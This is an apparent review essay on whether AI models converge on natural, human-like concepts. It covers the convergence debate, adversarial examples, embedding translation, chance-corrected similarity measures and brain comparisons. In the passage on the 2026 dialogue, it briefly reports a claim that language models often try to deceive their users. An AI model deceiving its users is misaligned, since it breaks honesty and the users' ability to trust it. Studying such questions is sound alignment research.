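Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, accepts that different minds often arrive at the same concepts but denies that this makes the concepts natural. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, he compares this convergence to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both needed to swim fast without wasting energy. The shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like sharks. Similarly, a concept could be common among minds that share some feature and absent from minds that lack it.

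Kulveit thinks some pressures on minds are close to universal. Computation uses energy, so every mind gains by compressing what it knows, for example by treating an apple as a single object. He therefore expects that even aliens would have arithmetic and some concept of an object. He expects they would also recognise liquids, containers and tools if they lived at a similar scale to people, and would have concepts like "money" and "promise" if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

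His main evidence that the match can be superficial comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels a photograph of an apple as an apple, as a person would. But an attacker can add a barely noticeable pattern that makes the network classify the picture as a toaster with high confidence. Similarly, adjusting an image to maximise the network's score for "apple" produces something people wouldn't call an apple. The network's concept agrees with the human one on ordinary photographs, but these are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Optimisation searches the rest, so it tends to find images on which the two concepts differ.

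Kulveit describes work by Fort and colleagues that narrowed the gap. They trained classifiers on several copies of each image at different resolutions and required the classification to stay the same across them. Attacks could still fool these networks, but only by changing the picture in ways that made sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. Kulveit concludes that networks trained on internet images converge on human-like visual concepts only if their architecture includes some constraint of this kind.

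Several readers couldn't see how this differed from the NAH. One said that the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws that limit flight are part of the same phenomenon. Animals wouldn't keep evolving wings if the laws were different, so the convergence is evidence about the world. Another argued that nearly all minds share the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to use few resources, but agreed that the NAH would be too weak to be interesting if convergence required much more than that.

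The classifier experiments don't settle this disagreement. The ordinary network was wrong to classify an apple with faint noise on it as a toaster, and Wentworth predicts shared concepts only among minds that are correct as well as efficient. The networks trained at several resolutions were harder to fool and more human-like, which fits his account. Still, the ordinary networks were good at the task their builders had set, and their performance on normal photographs didn't reveal that they would make this kind of mistake. Kulveit's argument is strongest here, because two minds can agree on nearly everything they ordinarily encounter and still have concepts that diverge under optimisation.

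Commenters also had a more technical dispute about whether any set of concepts could be objectively natural. If a concept is a cluster of similar things, it depends on how one measures similarity. Colours close together when described by their red, green and blue components may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Two minds might then share a cluster only because they happen to measure similarity in the same way.

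A defender of the NAH replied that information theory doesn't require clusters. Suppose someone draws points from two sources, then warps the plane until no clusters are visible. A statistician could still infer that there were two sources and make a decent guess at which one each point came from, because a reversible warp destroys no information. This answers the worry about coordinates in principle, but the sources may be very hard to recover in practice, which is the encoding problem again.

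Kulveit cares about this mainly because of moral concepts. Some people believe, based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3, that training can find a general and possibly natural concept of good. Kulveit doesn't know whether it has. He worries that the model's concept may be like the classifier's concept of an apple, which matches the human one in a great many cases but not under strong optimisation. One reader added that human moral instincts evolved in social primates, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share them. Another answered that instincts and concepts are separate, since people are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic but have concepts of both.

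In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange, two people argue over whether good is a natural abstraction. One, who goes by davidad, thinks leading language models grasped the concept somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On this view, the most efficient way to become skilled at strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. The other speaker thinks neither people nor machines have discovered such a concept, and that models give contradictory answers about what is right depending on the prompt.

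davidad concedes that models often try to deceive their users, but compares them to a student who understands calculus and still makes mistakes in an exam. The comparison is reasonable, but the evidence behind it is thin. davidad's confidence returned largely through long conversations with the models, and davidad doesn't think question-and-answer benchmarks can capture the concept. Conversations are much like the ordinary photographs in Kulveit's example. They can show that a model's concept of good resembles a human one in familiar cases, but they are poor evidence of what would happen if a powerful system optimised for it.

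### Convergence on human-made data

The classifiers in Kulveit's example and most of the vision models in the PRH experiments learned from pictures that people took. Some critics accept that networks trained this way converge, but think they converge on the world as people record it. Cameras and microphones capture roughly what human eyes and ears can detect, and people choose what to photograph and write about. If a vision model and a language model both learn the concept of a car, they may have learned what people's photographs and descriptions of cars have in common.

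An obvious response is to train networks on many more kinds of data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, which contain a great deal that nobody could see unaided. The critics answer that people also designed the instruments that collect this data, relying on human theories, and decided what to measure.

They also doubt that physics offers a single set of concepts that all minds could converge on. Physicists often treat light as rays, or as waves when finer detail matters. But where rays come to a focus, as in the bright curves at the bottom of a sunlit cup, ray theory predicts infinite brightness, so physicists need methods that draw on both theories. A network trained only on quantum simulations, or only on data about the large-scale structure of the universe, might develop concepts that have no counterpart among everyday objects.

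The argument about instruments is weaker than it may seem. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because their theory predicted the Higgs boson, but the prediction could have failed, because the world determines the result even when people choose what to measure. The argument about scales is a more serious problem for the PRH, which proposes one shared model of reality, than for the NAH. Wentworth already limits his claim to minds that deal with mostly the same environment, and he could say that a network trained on galaxies has a different environment.

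If today's networks have human concepts because they learned from human records, a change in training could remove the reason for the overlap, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on shared concepts. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts, makes up a growing share of training. It is also more likely than training on a huge body of text to produce a peculiar solution that happens to work.

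One experimenter replied to the critics with results that partly support them. A network trained on which items tend to occur near each other in time reached 97% accuracy in training when it could memorise its texts, but nothing it learned transferred to new material. A network of the same design, trained on a collection too large to memorise, reached only 42.75%, yet it sorted material from unseen novels into coherent groups without retraining. Convergence is evidently not automatic, since the same architecture can memorise or generalise depending on how much it has to compress its training data.

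Other results from the same work suggest that shared human data isn't the whole explanation. Shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal, so the network had learned from real sequences rather than superficial statistics. The method also worked on gene expression, the record of which genes are active in cells. In one test it scored 0.902, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a direct comparison of the same representations scored 0.534. Although people choose which cells to study, they don't decide which genes are active together, so human habits of description can't explain that structure. However, the experiments don't show that a differently built learner would group the genes the same way, which the NAH also requires.

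## How much the convergence experiments show

If networks form similar representations only because they were trained on similar images, those representations should match less closely on images unlike the training data. In 2024 one experimenter tested this with ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be unlike ImageNet, the photo collection used to train many vision models. The experimenter repeated the PRH analysis for a range of image classifiers and found that their alignment scores were still strongly correlated, though the correlation was much lower on randomly generated images.

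The random images rule out one trivial explanation, that large networks resemble each other on any input. But ImageNet-O consists of photographs of things people chose to photograph, so the test can't separate the effect of the world's structure from the effect of photographers' habits. The write-up also didn't include an explanation of how the experimenter computed the correlations, which a reader asked for.

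### From convergence to natural abstractions

The ImageNet-O result soon came up in an argument about whether Wentworth's research has any connection to reality. One participant cited it as a sign that the NAH roughly holds for today's AI and that the convergence reflects more than shallow similarity. Another rejected it as "just a context-free correlation matrix", with no analysis of the method or the data. That criticism is fair, and the post is weak evidence.

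The same critic objected more broadly that the mathematics of natural abstractions might be correct and still not predict which concepts a given AI will use. Nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of pressure, temperature or entropy, so humans did without some of the most natural concepts in physics for about 99.8% of their history. The NAH allows for such gaps, but they are a problem for any safety plan that needs a particular AI to have a particular concept.

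*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave defenders of the NAH better evidence. An embedding represents a whole passage of text as a list of numbers, and two models usually give the same passage completely different numbers. Translating between two models' embeddings normally requires passages that both models have processed, but Jha and colleagues did it without any such passages.

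The researchers ran a million Wikipedia passages through one model and a million different passages through the other. Without using any matched pairs of embeddings, they then trained a translator to convert each model's embeddings into a shared space and from there into the other model's format. Translated embeddings had to be indistinguishable from real ones to a second network trained to tell them apart. An embedding translated there and back had to end up roughly where it started, and passages that were close together before translation had to stay equally close afterwards. When the researchers dropped either of the last two requirements for one pair of models, accuracy fell to zero.

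They tested the translator on batches of 8,192 new passages, checking whether each translated embedding was closer to the right target than to any other. For models built on different underlying networks, it was right 82–100% of the time, while a random guess would be right once in 8,192 tries. The cosine similarity between translation and target, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, was between 0.74 and 0.87 for these pairs. The highest figure in the main results, 0.92, is less impressive because it comes from two models built on the same underlying network, whose embeddings could already be matched perfectly without translation.

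The method worked less well on text unlike its training text. On medical records, accuracy for models with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Accuracy was also much lower for CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text. At best, 35% of translations into CLIP's format found the right target.

One reader hoped that the method would also work on the internal activity of language models, which Jha and colleagues had not tested. If it did, researchers who had found a feature in one model could look for its counterpart in another. They could also look directly for alien concepts by translating a representation from model A to model B and back, then comparing the result with a round trip through the shared space alone. Anything preserved only in the second trip would be a candidate for a concept that A has and B lacks.

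Another reader worried that embeddings carry a lot of information unrelated to meaning, such as how often each word occurs, and that the translator might largely succeed by matching that information. The reader suggested training models in different languages and translating highly metaphorical sentences, which would correspond only in meaning. Another suggestion was to train models on two mathematically equivalent formulations of quantum mechanics and see whether they recognised the same theorems.

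The paper partly answers this worry. For some pairs of models, a standard tool could recover information about the contents of up to 80% of a sample of company emails from the translated embeddings alone. So the translations preserve meaning, whatever cues the translator used to find them. But all the models learned from human text, so the experiment can't show that minds with other sources of information would match as well.

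When asked whether the paper was evidence for the NAH, Wentworth said that it technically was, since it makes the hypothesis more probable, but he thought the right way to think about it in practice was "it's probably irrelevant". He assumes by default that in any empirical machine-learning paper, the authors are not measuring what they think they are measuring.

Wentworth's response to this paper is too quick, because he didn't identify a flaw in it. A better reason for caution is that successful translation, like a high neighbour score, doesn't isolate a compact concept in either model. His general suspicion is better supported, since at least one popular measure of convergence turned out to be measuring something else.

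### Chance similarity

Networks that have nothing in common can still get high similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, attributes this to the networks' width and depth. If a wide network describes each of 1,024 inputs with thousands of numbers, some of its patterns will match another network's by chance, and measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) count this as similarity. Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance. More capable networks tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores could rise even if they weren't converging.

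To correct for this, Gröger and his co-authors shuffled the captions so that photographs were paired with the wrong ones, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what scores luck can produce. If τ is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and s is the real score, then

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

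For example, a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would become 0.14, while a CKA score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.38 would become 0.03.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. The authors therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and present it as a refinement of the PRH rather than a refutation.

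*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two questions, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the researchers used a global measure that ignores distances. They linked all 1,024 items into a single network with the smallest possible total link length, once for the pictures and once for the captions, and counted the links that appeared in both.

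After correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected, and more capable models generally shared more. When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, both the local and the global scores fell sharply, and the upward trend with capability flattened. They conclude that models converge at both scales on which things are related, but much less on how closely they are related.

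However, their global measure overlaps with the local one more than its name suggests. In this kind of network, every item is linked to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the total. This helps explain why the two measures ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. The result shows that the agreement extends beyond isolated clusters, but it is weak evidence that the overall layouts match.

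### What happens with more data

A more serious problem for the PRH is that 1,024 items is a very small sample of the world. If one of the pictures shows a car, there may be only a few other cars in the collection, so a vision model and a language model will both list them as neighbours. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model can find captions about the same make of car. Both lists are reasonable, but they no longer overlap.

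Koepke and colleagues found that, with ten neighbours, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just caused by the measure. The score for vision and language held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of the total, or 150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million.

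Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that remained in the earlier results after the correction for chance is agreement about broad categories. The study by You et al. used the same 1,024 pairs, so the same limit applies to its results.

Huh and colleagues suggested that short captions might explain some of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this with descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved with longer descriptions but stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, agreement between vision and language models on the full ordering of similarities was only 51–58% of the agreement among good vision models. So vision and language models seem to organise fine detail differently, even when the text is detailed.

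This counts against the strong form of the PRH. It counts less against the NAH, because two minds can share the concept of a car and disagree about which cars are most alike. But alignment often depends on fine distinctions. A hospital's AI has to distinguish a patient who consents from one who has given in to pressure, and agreement about broad categories is little reassurance that it can.

The two most recent groups to test whether alignment rises with capability got different results. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that alignment with vision levelled off among the strongest, at least when they measured strength by tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) attributes much of the problem to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and scores on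 a broad knowledge test was 0.46 with those captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. Cutting the descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so their quality seems to matter more than their length.

With the better captions, alignment scores between vision and language models rose above 0.3, about twice the best figure from 2024, while models of the same type scored about 0.5. The trend looks real for newer models. However, this study again used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so it doesn't show that newer models have the finer agreement missing from Koepke's larger collections. Alignment also didn't correlate significantly with performance on mathematics problems.

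### Similar representations and similar reasoning

Two networks may represent a question in the same way but answer it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main comparison, among 14 of the models, found that representations were more alike on the problems that fewer models solved. The average CKA similarity score was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. One would expect the opposite if models converge because they have understood reality.

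Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly, while science and common-sense questions allow several ways to reach the right answer.

They also divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict whether its answer would be correct. The models' average similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that models take in a question similarly but diverge in producing an answer.

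A further experiment tested whether the models use the information they share. A classifier trained on one model's internal activity to predict whether its answers were correct was 66% accurate on other models. That is only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome, which would be right 62.9% of the time. Removing the relevant activity changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test on a larger set of problems.

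Untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Usama and Chang take this to mean that much of the similarity comes from the networks' shared architecture. The result also weakens their comparison of hard and easy problems, which uses CKA without the correction for chance. A nearest-neighbour measure showed the same difference between hard and easy problems, but untrained networks also scored as more alike on it. The figure of 0.274 is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 that the same paper reports for similarity in the deep layers. None of the models is newer than 2024.

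The study isn't strong evidence against the NAH, because systems can share concepts but reason differently with them, just as two doctors can agree on what an infection is but not on how to treat it. The study matters more for people who want to control an AI through its concepts, because finding a familiar concept inside a network doesn't show that the network's behavior depends on it.

### Comparisons with human brains

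Comparisons between networks can't show whether any shared concepts are human ones, but some researchers have applied the same methods to brains. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla built a separate representation for each person, then tried to rotate one person's representation onto another's without using any photograph that both had seen. A rotation keeps all distances the same, so this can work only if the two representations already have nearly the same shape.

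They then tested the rotations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. The correct photograph's average rank was 2.70 out of 515, compared with 258 expected by chance. This is impressive evidence that people's visual systems organise scenes alike. But people have similar brains, so the result doesn't show that a very different kind of mind would organise scenes the same way.

Direct comparisons between brains and AI are less clear. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies, most of which fitted a formula to predict brain activity from a model's internal activity. Larger and more capable models generally gave better predictions, which the reviewers see as support for the PRH. However, when one of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.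 A larger model supplies more numbers for the formula to use, which is much the same problem Gröger and his co-authors found with width. A good prediction also shows only that the relevant information is somewhere in the model, not that the model divides up the world as people do.

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, using data from six people watching a television series. The models that captured the recordings best had representations more like those of language models in overall layout, but not consistently in nearest neighbours. This is the reverse of the pattern Gröger's team found for vision and language, although six viewers of one series are too few to settle much.

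The inputs in these studies are mostly photographs, videos, captions and ordinary text, so the results mainly concern objects, scenes and topics. None of the studies isolates reflective concepts such as "easy to understand", and none checks whether a network's concept of consent, corrigibility or human welfare has the same boundaries as the human one. The closest study, covered in López-Cardona and colleagues' review, used brain scans of people making moral judgements. It tested whether training language models on moral reasoning, or on the scans themselves, made them better at predicting brain activity. Neither kind of training helped consistently. Even a clear improvement would not have shown whether the models and the people would judge an unfamiliar case the same way.
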